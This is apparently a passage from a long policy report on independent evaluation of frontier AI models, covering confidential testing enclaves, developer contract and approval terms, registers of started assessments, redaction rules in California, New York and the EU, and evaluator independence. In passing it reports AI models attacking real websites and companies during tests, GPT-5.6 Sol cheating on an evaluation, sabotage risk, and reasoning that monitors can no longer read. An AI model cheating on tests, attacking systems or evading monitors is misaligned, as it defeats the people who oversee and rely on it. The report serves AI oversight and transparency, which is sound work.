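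1. AVERI obtained unpublished prompts from MLCommons, a consortium that makes AI benchmarks. In a second test, Singapore's AI safety institute used its own.
2. Google DeepMind and the evaluator each submitted their confidential material through PySyft, software made by the nonprofit OpenMined, and PySyft managed the approvals for what would run.
3. The model answered the prompts inside an *enclave* on Google's cloud service. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer, designed so that even the computer's owner can't look inside while it works.
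4. The evaluators never saw the model's weights, and Google DeepMind never saw the prompts or the responses.

Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had rehearsed the method in 2024, but only with an old public model and public questions. The new test was the first in which both sides used confidential material.

But this was a black-box test of a small model already on sale. It doesn't show that the method would work for an unreleased frontier model, for an agent that spends days on a task, or for an evaluator who needs to inspect activations. The evaluators also had to trust an enclave on Google's own cloud. Charnock and colleagues also mention the inconvenience of needing everyone involved to be online at the same time.

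An enclave that hides prompts and responses from the developer also conflicts with the lessons of the summer, because the developer can't notice if its model is attacking a real website. The evaluator would have to do all the monitoring, and the developer would have to trust it to do that well. An enclave also can't replace talking to the people who trained the model.

### Access by law and access by contract

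FDA reviewers have a legal right to see a drug company's data and a legal duty to keep its trade secrets confidential. Each rule makes the other easier to accept, because a company that has to reveal its manufacturing process has good reason to want reviewers punished for disclosing it.

AI evaluators mostly rely on contracts instead, such as METR's non-disclosure agreement with OpenAI. The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* notes that developers generally set the conditions for testing. Even the American government's AI testing centre has relied on voluntary agreements, according to Hurel and colleagues. Critics could complain when OpenAI's November terms fell short of what Altman had promised in September, but no evaluator could require the company to keep the promise.

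Contracts do have the advantage of speed. Evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and little more than a year later they had desks inside Anthropic. Legislators rarely move that fast. A legal right to information also does little good if the regulator doesn't use it. The EMA, for example, failed to ask for the full reports of at least 15 Tamiflu trials.

Applying the duty of secrecy to AI evaluators requires more care than applying the right of access. Secrecy helped the FDA obtain complete files, but it also kept reviewers from telling doctors about failed antidepressant trials. A law that copied both rules would give AI evaluators much more access but might allow them to disclose less than they can now.

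## What may an outside evaluator of an AI model publish?

AI evaluators' contracts with developers now mostly determine what they can disclose. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes three excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, and the names used for the two parties vary between them, so they probably come from more than one contract. An evaluator may have agreed to only some of these terms.

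### OpenAI's terms, clause by clause

The first excerpt lets an evaluator use its work for research and publication on three conditions. The use can't be commercial, and it can't disclose OpenAI's confidential information without advance written permission. The evaluator must also submit the text to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing" before publishing it. The excerpt doesn't limit OpenAI's grounds for refusing or set a deadline for responding.

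OpenAI says it reviews these texts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR understood the review of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation to be a check for confidential material only. The difference matters because a developer that dislikes a conclusion will often believe it is inaccurate.

The second excerpt defines confidential information broadly, as anything the evaluator learns through the work about OpenAI's business, products, technology or research. The definition also includes the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the agreement, so an evaluator bound by this clause would need OpenAI's permission even to tell readers what it had agreed to. The exceptions are information that is already public, that the evaluator already had, or that it properly received from someone else.

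OpenAI treats the outputs of a non-public model as confidential, along with anything the evaluator "created or discovered" by using it. A model is non-public if OpenAI has not released that version or snapshot to the general public by the proposed publication date. If an evaluator found that such a model lies to its users in one task out of 20, that finding would be OpenAI's confidential information, even though it reveals nothing about how the model works. The EMA, by contrast, no longer regards clinical trial data as commercially confidential.

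Releasing the model removes only part of this restriction. Evaluators often test early snapshots, or versions that answer any request, which are never released to the public. Under these terms, results from those versions would stay confidential even after the ordinary model is released.

Under the third excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends two years after OpenAI discloses the information, except that the evaluator must protect trade secrets for as long as they remain trade secrets. This is shorter than the ten years that a drug company's confidentiality claim lasts at the FDA, but new AI models come out quickly. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025 and its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol less than 11 months later. By the time an evaluator could freely publish a warning about GPT-5, most people would have moved on to its successors. The first excerpt separately requires written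 approval, and it is unclear whether that requirement also ends after two years.

The same excerpt exempts results from publicly available versions of a model when they appear in noncommercial research. An evaluator with that contract could test a public version and publish the results in such research, while one bound by the first excerpt would apparently still need approval. The third excerpt also allows disclosures that a law or court requires, but the evaluator must try to limit them and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

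The developer's approval matters most when a conclusion depends on information that only the developer could have provided. In November 2025, METR judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a low-risk improvement on earlier models, partly because OpenAI had not changed the model's architecture or training incentives in a way that greatly affected the risk. METR could hardly have known this without OpenAI's help. If METR had found a dangerous change, that conclusion would have depended on the same kind of information, and OpenAI could have refused to approve it. There is no evidence that OpenAI has blocked a conclusion this way, but readers who see only approved reports couldn't tell if it had.

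### What is known about other developers

In its October 2026 announcement about independent evaluators, Anthropic says it wants them to share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public rather than everything they see, because some of that material would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic also says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. METR's reports give the precise terms, which changed that autumn.

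Anthropic could veto the whole text of the review published on 20 October. After receiving its comments, Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes, mostly to wording but also to improve part of their method, and changed no conclusions. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic's announcement and expected different terms in future. Two weeks later, METR described terms that let Anthropic redact non-public information. In return, METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. This right to make a materiality statement matters because a developer could otherwise treat the existence of a redaction as confidential too.

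Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI accepted published terms when they joined METR's pilot assessment in early 2026. Those terms don't necessarily apply to Google DeepMind's other evaluations.

Government institutes have been working on what a good evaluation report should contain. The UK institute, AISI, reports that an international network of such bodies has completed its first guidance on best practice. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, says that disclosure should aim to let readers interpret the results, use them in deployment decisions, judge the evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, repeat it. These aims are sensible, but an evaluator also needs a contract that lets it meet them.

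### Three ways to share control

METR's report on GPT-5 followed OpenAI's usual procedure, in which the company reviewed and approved the text before publication. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, later listed what had been removed:

- details and exact wording of an "assurance checklist",
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning,
- some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI six days before publication.

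According to Sato, none of these cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone. The list gives readers a rough idea of what they missed. But Sato posted it in a comment on the online forum LessWrong, where a customer or legislator reading the report would be unlikely to find it.

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 gave the companies less control over the text. METR describes a process that worked roughly as follows.

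1. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a range of non-public information.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. Until it approved any of that information, it could leave the project without METR telling the public.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date. It made minor edits in response, but it didn't need their approval.

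The companies could redact or anonymise information about themselves, but not about one another. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that this judgement was subjective, and that the text did not note the companies' removal of several interesting details that supported its main claims.

METR also explained how its need for good relations with the companies had affected the report. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. A careful editor might cut such claims anyway, but would presumably be just as strict about flattering ones. The companies therefore influenced the report even without a veto. Still,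 METR's account is unusually frank, which makes the report easier to interpret.

The *AEF-1 standard* goes further on paper. Members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, developed it. SecureBio, which has described how it applies the standard to its biosecurity tests, controls the analysis, interpretation and wording of its public reports. A developer sees the report in advance and can identify confidential business information for removal, but has no authority to hide the model's performance or an unfavourable finding. SecureBio tells readers whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

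SecureBio also withholds dangerous biological information on its own initiative. To decide what counts as dangerous, it uses an existing list of material that AI models should refuse to provide, consults people from universities, civil society and governments, or does both. Because SecureBio makes the decision, a developer can't use public safety as a pretext for removing an embarrassing result.

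| | METR on GPT-5 | Frontier Risk Report | AEF-1 as SecureBio applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the final say on the public text | OpenAI | METR | SecureBio |
| What the developer can have removed | Anything it won't approve, unless the passage relies only on public information | Non-public information about itself | Confidential business information, but not unfavourable results |
| What readers learn about the cuts | A METR employee listed them afterwards | METR mentions those it considers highly relevant | SecureBio states whether they affect its conclusions |
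| Whether an assessment can disappear | Yes, if OpenAI refuses approval | Yes, if the company leaves in time | Possibly, since SecureBio doesn't promise a report on every assessment |

The main weakness of SecureBio's version is in the last row. SecureBio publishes its own report "for results where public disclosure is appropriate", which leaves it free to publish nothing. It may have good reasons to withhold a report, such as a finding that would be dangerous to publish. But its principles contain no rule for an assessment that a developer ends early, so an evaluator could follow them all and still leave the public unaware that a test took place.

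SecureBio's principles also seem to conflict with OpenAI's published contract terms. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before their release. If it signed the terms OpenAI published in 2025, OpenAI could have refused to approve an unfavourable report. SecureBio may have negotiated better terms, or OpenAI may have let it publish what it wanted. Readers could tell which if evaluators published the relevant clauses of each contract with their results.

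### How much evidence to include

An evaluator could be free to publish its conclusion and still give readers too little evidence to check it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible. In Cotra's view, outsiders have to trust that METR isn't lying about what it saw, but they shouldn't also have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions.

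Cotra's case for publishing evidence starts from how little anyone knows about the risk of losing control of AI. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and most of the companies' safety claims are too vague to confirm or refute. AI evaluators have no accepted standard like the one auditors use to check a company's accounts, so a verdict without published evidence is mostly an expert opinion. Publishing the evidence would let independent scientists, who gain much less than company employees from faster AI development, help set the standards. It would also expose evaluators who were careless or too friendly to the companies.

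Cotra also expects that companies would learn from one another's safety work. Competitors struggle to share such details privately, for social and legal reasons, so they rely on what others publish. But developers are most reluctant to publish details that help competitors, which is the reason Anthropic gave for redacting METR's October assessment. A developer can publish a method that does little besides improve safety, such as a better way to monitor agents, without giving up much of its advantage. The conflict arises when the evidence for a safety conclusion would also show competitors how to speed up their research.

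Cotra doesn't expect evaluators to publish everything. For example, METR's report on OpenAI's Hugging Face incident has an appendix on methods, but METR didn't publish its prompts or code. Cotra thinks a careful reader could still interpret that report about as well as METR could.

Developers have so far described the problem in more general terms. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, recommends clear methods, comprehensive results and openness about limitations. It also recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary". An evaluator can meet the first recommendation only if the developer doesn't interpret the second too strictly. The paper leaves the rules for sharing findings to future work.

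### When an assessment disappears

Suppose evaluators begin ten assessments of AI models, and seven turn out well for the developers and three badly. Developers silently withdraw from two of the three bad ones, so evaluators publish eight reports, only one of them unfavourable.

| | Assessments the public knows about | Unfavourable results | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | – | 3 | 30% |
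| Without a register | 8 | 1 | 12.5% |
| With a register of started assessments | 10, two without a report | Between 1 and 3 | 10% to 30% |

Even if every published report were accurate, the overall picture would still be wrong. A materiality statement wouldn't help, because it would appear in a report, and the two missing assessments have no reports.

A register wouldn't reveal what the evaluators found in the two missing cases. A developer might have cancelled the model or run out of staff to answer questions. But a missing report would still be evidence. Suppose that, over many assessments, developers withdraw from two-thirds of the unfavourable ones, and one in ten of the favourable ones also ends early for innocent reasons. The share of missing reports that hide an unfavourable result would be

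$$\frac{0.3 \times \frac{2}{3}}{0.3 \times \frac{2}{3} + 0.7 \times 0.1} \approx 0.74$$

In Turner's first antidepressant study the share was even higher, since 22 of the 23 unpublished trials had negative or questionable results.

These AI numbers are invented, and nobody outside the process can supply real ones. Readers of the Frontier Risk Report know that four companies took part, but they can't tell whether a fifth started and left. METR's list of its public evaluation reports has 15 entries from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 of them produced in partnership with developers. Like the index of a medical journal, it covers only published work, so someone looking for missing assessments would need a list of all those METR began.

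### What a register could record

A rule modelled on clinical trial registers could require the evaluator to record each assessment before testing begins, when neither the evaluator nor the developer knows the result. An independent registrar would keep the entry sealed at first.

| When | What the evaluator records | When the public sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing begins | Names of the developer and evaluator, a codename for the model, the risks to be tested, the main measurements, and who can redact or veto the report | When the developer releases the model, or on a fixed date if that comes first |
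| If the plan changes | What changed, when and why | With the original entry |
| When the work stops | Whether the evaluator finished and, if not, who ended the assessment | With the original entry |
| Soon after the entry becomes public | A report, or a statement explaining why there isn't one | Immediately |

The planned measurements matter because authors can publish a study and still hide its main result, as happened with 11 of the antidepressant trials. The scoring rule also matters, as it did when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated. METR has a standard rule for scoring cheating, but it also published the results under alternative rules. A less scrupulous evaluator could look at all the results and report only the one its client preferred. Registering the scoring rule in advance would make that much easier to spot.

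AI evaluators need more freedom to change their plans than people running a drug trial. An evaluator may notice something odd on the second day and reasonably spend the rest of the week on it. The register should allow such changes if the evaluator adds a dated note, so that readers can distinguish planned tests from those added later. It shouldn't include secret test questions. The evaluator could instead register a cryptographic fingerprint of its full plan, a short code calculated from the file. Any change to the file would produce a different code, so the evaluator could later prove what it had planned without revealing the questions in advance.

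The main reason to seal the entry is to keep unreleased models secret. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know who the developer is and when the evaluation will take place, and they refer to the model by a codename. If a public entry showed that METR had begun testing an OpenAI model, rivals would learn that a release might be near.

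A delay solves this if it has a fixed time limit. If the register waited for the model's release, a developer could keep an entry secret permanently by abandoning the model or using it only inside the company. American trial law had a similar gap for abandoned drugs until 2017. A limit of, say, one year from the start of testing would close the gap for AI models and still protect most launch plans. For an assessment like the Frontier Risk Report, which covered whole companies and wasn't tied to any release, only the time limit would apply.

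### Who would enforce it

The record of trial registration suggests that requiring registration in return for something a company still wants works better than threatening fines that nobody imposes. Evaluators could follow the journal editors' example and agree to register every assessment before starting it. The AI Evaluator Forum seems a natural place to start, because its members already share a standard. A developer that wanted a favourable report from a member would then have to accept registration before it knew the result.

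This would give evaluators less power than the journal editors had, because a developer can publish its own tests when it releases a model, or hire an evaluator that hasn't joined the agreement. Regulators could help by recognising only registered assessments. The European Commission, for example, could decline to count an unregistered assessment when it judges whether a developer has kept its Code of Practice promise to use outside evaluators.

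Someone would also have to read the entries, which European regulators apparently failed to do with some trial results. This should be easier in AI, at least for now. METR's list averages about four reports a year, and only a handful of evaluators test frontier models, so a small staff could probably check every entry.

### Would developers refuse to take part?

Developers could respond to stricter terms by refusing evaluation, since most of this work is voluntary. METR offered silent withdrawal partly to maintain good working relationships with the companies. Even an abandoned assessment can do some good, because the company may have read METR's private findings and fixed a problem. If the prospect of a public entry kept that company away, neither it nor METR would learn anything.

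Recent experience gives some reason to think developers would accept some stricter terms. Four developers joined the Frontier Risk Report pilot without a right to approve the report, and METR says they gave it more direct access to non-public information than it had received in earlier work. In the autumn, Anthropic gave METR deeper access and the right to tell readers about important redactions. But all four companies in the pilot could leave silently, so their participation doesn't show that they would have joined without that option.

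A refusal would at least be easier to see than a silent withdrawal. If one large developer had no entries on the register and its competitors had several, customers and journalists could ask why. Publishing only the number of withdrawals would be gentler on developers, but there are so few frontier developers that readers who learned that five had started and four had finished could probably guess which one had withdrawn.

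A better compromise would be for METR to allow silent withdrawal only until testing begins and to record any later withdrawal on the register. In METR's pilot, a company could read its private report before deciding whether to stay. With the earlier deadline, a company worried about leaks or the amount of work could still back out, but it would have to decide before it knew whether the results were good.

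## How should redactions in AI safety reports be judged?

Even evaluators with the final say over their own text usually agree to some cuts, and developers redact their own safety reports. Readers can't tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing result. California, New York and the EU now have rules on redactions, and METR has reviewed some of Anthropic's by comparing the company's public risk reports with the full versions.

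### What the law lets developers remove

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments, the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, so it does not cover capable models trained with fewer.

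A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

The FDA protects confidential commercial information (CCI), a broad category that is not on California's list of grounds for redaction. On paper, a developer in California therefore can't black out a passage just because it is commercially awkward. The difference may be smaller in practice, because SB 53 doesn't define a trade secret and American states generally define one more broadly than the FDA does.

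More seriously, no official has to check the redactions, and the redaction clause gives nobody a right to see the full text. California's attorney general can seek penalties for violations, but would first need some reason to suspect a particular redaction. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer might therefore break the law if its redactions made the report misleading, even if each one had a plausible reason.

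New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same redaction clause and takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier, stricter version would have required developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to the state's attorney general and homeland security division and to hire an independent auditor every year, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The governor signed an amended law in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and that version contains neither requirement.

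Large developers must send officials in both states summaries of any catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. The public doesn't get these summaries, which are exempt from public records laws. But a summary written by the developer won't help an official judge what the developer redacted in other documents.

### Europe's two versions

The EU's Code of Practice gives officials much more information. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, a signatory gives a *Model Report* to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, though the office can allow up to 15 more business days if the developer submits an interim version. The developer may redact the report only where national security law requires it.

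The Model Report includes all test results relevant to the model's most serious risks, along with at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The random choice stops a developer from showing only its most reassuring examples. The AI Office can ask for more examples and a detailed description of the model's architecture.

Under the Code, the public gets a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The developer may remove anything whose publication would weaken its safeguards, as well as "sensitive commercial information", a broader category than California's trade secrets. It doesn't have to mark or explain the removals.

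| | California and New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial material that a developer may cut | Trade secrets | Sensitive commercial information |
| What readers learn about a cut | Its character and justification, where safe to describe | Nothing, unless the developer volunteers it |
| Who gets the full text | No official automatically; the developer keeps it for five years | The AI Office |

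European officials can therefore spot a misleading public summary more easily than American officials can, but European readers have less right than American readers to know that anything is missing. In *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, Margoni and King (2026) describe this as a broader pattern in the Act, in which sensitive information goes to narrower audiences who must keep it confidential.

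The officials who receive the full text then have to protect it. Article 78 of the European Union's AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" to assess the risk and do their job, and they must delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion reduces the damage from a future leak, but anyone who later investigates the authority's decision may have to rely on the developer's copy.

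Article 78 leaves officials free to issue warnings. An exception taken from EU trade secrets law can also protect people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. An official who found a dangerous flaw in a Model Report could warn the public about it, but could not ordinarily publish the report for outside experts to check the official's reasoning.

### METR's four tests

In 2025 Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its planned redactions to a risk report. The report concerned *sabotage*, meaning harmful actions a model might take on its own initiative that could contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) compares the redacted and unredacted versions using four tests.

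| Test | What the reviewer asks |
|---|---|
| Scope | What kind of material did the company cut, and how much? |
| Justification | Is the reason it gave the public accurate? |
| Balance | Is the cut a reasonable compromise between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency? |
| Materiality | Does the missing text bear on the reviewer's disagreements with the report? |

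A redaction can be unreasonable even if the reason given for it is accurate. This might happen, for example, if a company redacted its only evidence of a serious danger as a "trade secret".

Anthropic's redactions in 2025 were fairly small. They covered technical details such as how it filtered training data and how its models differed from one generation to the next. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, and METR confirmed this, which gave readers some assurance that Anthropic had removed nothing else.

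METR thought the redactions were reasonable, but some of the redacted information was important to its conclusions. Anthropic had withheld an estimate of how much more *effective compute* it used for Claude Opus 4 than for an earlier model, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in training methods. METR relied on both the estimate and the details when it accepted Anthropic's account of what the models could do, so it recommended a public summary. In the final version, Anthropic said that it had shared both with METR, but did not reveal them. A company can have a good reason to withhold very important information, but readers should at least be told that it exists.

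In March 2026, METR applied the same tests to the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers five redactions.

| Anthropic's stated reason | Redactions | METR's opinion of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property protection | 4 | Appropriate for three; the fourth passage was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property |
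| Public safety | 1 | "Public safety and operational security" would be more appropriate |

METR found that publishing any of the five redacted passages in full would have had some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk. But it thought Anthropic could release some of the information in one passage with little downside. The redacted material did not greatly influence METR's conclusions, and METR indicated where it had used any.

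The label on a redaction matters because it is all that most readers will ever see of the passage. "Public safety" suggests that Anthropic was protecting other people, while "operational security" indicates that it was also protecting itself. The other mistake could have legal consequences. If a developer made the same cut in a document required by SB 53, commercial sensitivity alone would not justify it. The developer would have to show that the passage was a trade secret or fell under another permitted ground.

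METR's test of materiality, as worded, covers only redactions that bear on METR's disagreements with the developer. It would not cover a redacted passage that was the main reason METR accepted a reassuring conclusion. METR avoided this problem in practice by also reporting how the redacted material had influenced its own conclusions. A good materiality statement should tell readers whether the evaluator would have reached the same conclusion from the public text alone and, if not, whether the redacted evidence made the model look safer or more dangerous.

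### Evidence that was never in the report

A developer can also keep evidence secret by leaving it out of the report, which requires no redaction. During the March review, METR asked Anthropic for clarification or more information on more than two dozen points. METR did not assess whether each piece of information it received privately should have been in the report.

Some of Anthropic's private answers affected METR's review. METR dropped one criticism after Anthropic explained why Opus 4.6 had become less likely to refuse to help with AI safety research, but readers don't learn what the explanation was. Anthropic also disclosed methodological problems with one of its experiments, which METR described to readers. METR said these problems made it slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

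Readers can see some of the effect of these exchanges because METR published two reviews, one of Anthropic's original draft and one of a revised version. The later review contains two fewer significant criticisms and six fewer minor ones, and METR lists what it removed. METR recommends the review of the original draft. Anthropic could have vetoed either review, but it obtained only one change, a rewording of a minor criticism to reveal less about how it had trained the model.

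The omissions mattered more in a third review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May. It covered a different Anthropic report, from February 2026, on the risk that AI could automate research. METR had no specific redactions to judge, but Anthropic's argument relied heavily on evidence that it had only summarised, including a survey of 16 employees. METR again did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the evidence itself.

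According to Anthropic's report, none of the 16 believed that Opus 4.6 met the company's threshold, which concerned whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five had initially given less reassuring answers, and Anthropic had followed up with them. METR learned in private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR considered the published sentence inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it. Readers who checked the report only for redactions would not have noticed the problem.

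An evaluator could reduce this problem by listing each kind of evidence the developer supplied privately and applying the four tests to the list. METR already does part of this. In 2025 it described the private documents it had received and published the checklist of questions it had asked Anthropic, though it could not publish the answers.

### What readers need to check a result

Careful redaction is of little use if the original report was too vague to check. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The standard includes a six-part checklist and draws on advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

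| Part | Examples of what the report should include |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The results that would establish or rule out a dangerous ability; a sample question and answer |
| The test and its scoring | The number and type of questions; how the graders worked and how often they agreed |
| How testers used the model | The exact version; which safeguards were on; what the testers did to get its best performance |
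| Results | Average or best scores, with uncertainty and the number of runs |
| Comparison | How people did on the same test and how the testers recruited them, or another point of comparison |
| Interpretation | What would have disproved the conclusion; how long staff had to study the results before release; notable disagreements |

Even the number of questions on a test can affect how a score should be interpreted. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%. With 830 correct answers out of 1,000, the score would be the same, but the interval would narrow to roughly 81% to 85%. If the developer had promised extra safeguards for any model whose true ability exceeded 80%, the longer test would give good evidence that the safeguards were required, while the shorter one would leave it in doubt. Readers could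 not tell which was the case if the developer published the score but redacted the number of questions.

Details of how testers used the model matter for a similar reason. A low score might mean that the model lacks a dangerous ability, or only that its safeguards were on and it refused to answer. McCaslin and colleagues also mention that OpenAI once made the questions in a published multiple-choice test open-ended. This made the test harder and more realistic, but readers can't properly interpret scores from an altered test unless the developer documents the change.

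STREAM measures how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is. A poor test could fully meet the standard, although with that reporting outside experts would be much more likely to notice its faults.

Canada's ISED treats openness as the default in its guidance. It wants evaluators to explain at least the test's purpose and method, the model's settings, the limitations and any conflicts of interest. The guidance distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough information to understand the result without learning how to misuse the model. Trusted bodies such as governments can see more under suitable controls, and developers may need all the details of a weakness to fix it.

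When evaluators withhold a set of test questions, ISED recommends that they describe how they made and checked the questions, and perhaps include some harmless artificial examples. McCaslin and colleagues suggest showing sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and printing that party's statement in the report. The statement would be worth much more if the developer could not edit or omit it.

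### Six sensitive passages

Suppose an evaluator finishes a report on a model two weeks before the model's release, and the developer asks to redact six passages. The evaluator could publish each passage, delay it, summarise it, or show it only to a regulator.

| Passage | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Test score.** The model answered 83 of 100 questions about laboratory problems correctly, while experts averaged 61. | Publish | This is the finding itself, and it wouldn't help a rival build a better model. |
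| **Testing method.** The full set of questions and the prompts that got the best answers. | Summarise | Published questions could end up in training data and ruin the test. |
| **Model design.** A change that cut the cost of training by a third. | Regulator only | Rivals could copy it, and the risk finding doesn't depend on it. |
| **Hazardous biology.** The model's correct explanation of a difficult step in making a dangerous virus. | Regulator only | It could help an attacker, and waiting won't make it safer. |
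| **Safeguard weakness.** A way round the model's filters that still works. | Delay | Attackers could use it before the developer fixes it. |
| **Release date.** The day the model goes on sale. | Delay | Rivals could use it now, but the secret expires in two weeks. |

The developer may dislike the test score most because it could alarm customers and legislators, but SB 53 does not list bad publicity as a ground for redaction. The evaluator should also publish the number of questions and the experts' score, since a score of 83% would mean something different if the experts had averaged 95%.

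The summary should describe the testing method by giving the type of questions, the scoring rule, how the evaluator checked the answers, and one harmless example. This would let another evaluator judge whether the test was sensible, but not repeat it exactly. The full questions could go to a government institute that wants to run them itself.

The decision about redacting the model's design would change if the cheaper training had also made the model's reasoning harder for people to read. Anyone relying on monitors that read this reasoning would need to know that the monitors had become less reliable. The evaluator should then publish that consequence and disclose the engineering details only to the regulator. The EU Code treats major efficiency gains and any loss of readable reasoning as relevant to the AI Office, which should be told about both.

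"Regulator only" should restrict access to the biology passage more tightly than access to the design change. Only vetted specialists who need the biological details should see them, and the evaluator should send them through a secure channel. The public can still learn that the model correctly explained a step that experts consider a serious obstacle, and that an independent biologist confirmed this. Readers can then understand why the evaluator is worried without learning anything that would help someone make the virus.

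The safeguard weakness needs a disclosure deadline, because a developer could otherwise keep it secret by never fixing it. The evaluator should immediately tell the developer everything, and tell the public that testers got past the filters and how serious the problem is. It could publish a general description after the fix, or after 90 days, a common deadline in software security. If the weakness were still dangerous on day 90, an independent body could grant an extension. The exact prompts might have to stay secret longer, because prompts that work on one model sometimes work on others.

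A model's release date is public once the model is out, and SB 53 requires developers to publish it. But readers should also learn when the evaluator delivered its results. A developer that receives them two weeks before release has some time to respond to a bad finding, while one that receives them the day before has almost none.

The report would also need a materiality statement, such as "Our conclusion about biological risk depends partly on a passage that we have shown only to the regulator. Without it, we would have rated the risk lower." The public would then know that the withheld passage raised the risk rating. If the developer instead gave all six redactions the single label "intellectual property", the label would be accurate for the design change but misleading for most of the rest.

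### An arbiter who can overrule the company

METR could criticise Anthropic's redactions but had no power to reverse them, even when it concluded in March that Anthropic could release part of one passage. Persuasion can work, as it did when Anthropic added the descriptions that METR had requested in 2025. But it works best on companies that already want to be open, which are probably the least likely to make bad redactions.

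Under the EMA's procedure, a drug company has to justify each commercial redaction to the agency, which can reject it. The EMA rejected about three-quarters of the proposed redactions in the first year, while METR thought all five of Anthropic's were reasonable on balance. Five redactions are too few to show why the results differ. Anthropic may have chosen its redactions more carefully. METR may also have been more lenient, since it needed the company's cooperation and Anthropic could veto the review.

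In *Artificial Intelligence between Transparency and Secrecy*, Spina Alì and Yu proposed adapting some of the pharmaceutical sector's solutions to the draft AI Act. The AI Office now seems best placed to try this, because it receives the full Model Report and can compare it with the public summary. It could begin by asking developers to list what they removed and why. However, the Code has no procedure for rejecting a removal, and the office might need new legal powers to order publication. In California or New York, an arbiter would first need a right to see the unredacted text.

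The workload should be manageable. The EMA considered hundreds of proposed commercial redactions in its first year, whereas Anthropic's March report had five redactions. An arbiter for AI would need people who understand model training, cybersecurity and biology, but probably not many.

An arbiter of redactions in AI safety reports could do more harm than the EMA, whose mistaken release of a laboratory method may cost a company money. If the arbiter wrongly published a step in making a virus, people could die, and nobody could take the information back. It would make sense to let the arbiter reject commercial redactions alone, but require specialists to agree before it publishes anything that the developer or evaluator has marked as hazardous. Developers would then have a reason to relabel commercial secrets as hazards, so the arbiter would have to check the label before applying the stricter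 rule.

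## Can an evaluator be independent of the company it tests?

METR's need for Anthropic's cooperation is only one of the ties that can bias an outside evaluator. A company can influence an evaluator in at least four ways. It can pay the evaluator, control access to the next model, and decide what the evaluator tests and how. It can also hire the evaluator's staff, some of whom may have come from the company. Discussions of these conflicts usually focus on money, but an evaluator that takes none can still depend heavily on access, so readers of an "independent" report need to know which of these ties the evaluator has avoided.

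A company's control over what gets tested is the easiest tie to overlook, because a report can mislead even if every sentence in it is accurate. Brundage and colleagues use the term *abstraction error* for the mistake of judging a whole company by one part of it. A developer has many models and versions, some of which only its own staff use. If it lets an evaluator test only its flagship public model, the evaluator may correctly find that model well controlled and never learn about a riskier internal one. American drug law largely removes this choice by requiring a drug's sponsor to report every study of the drug that it sponsored.

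### Regulators funded by fees

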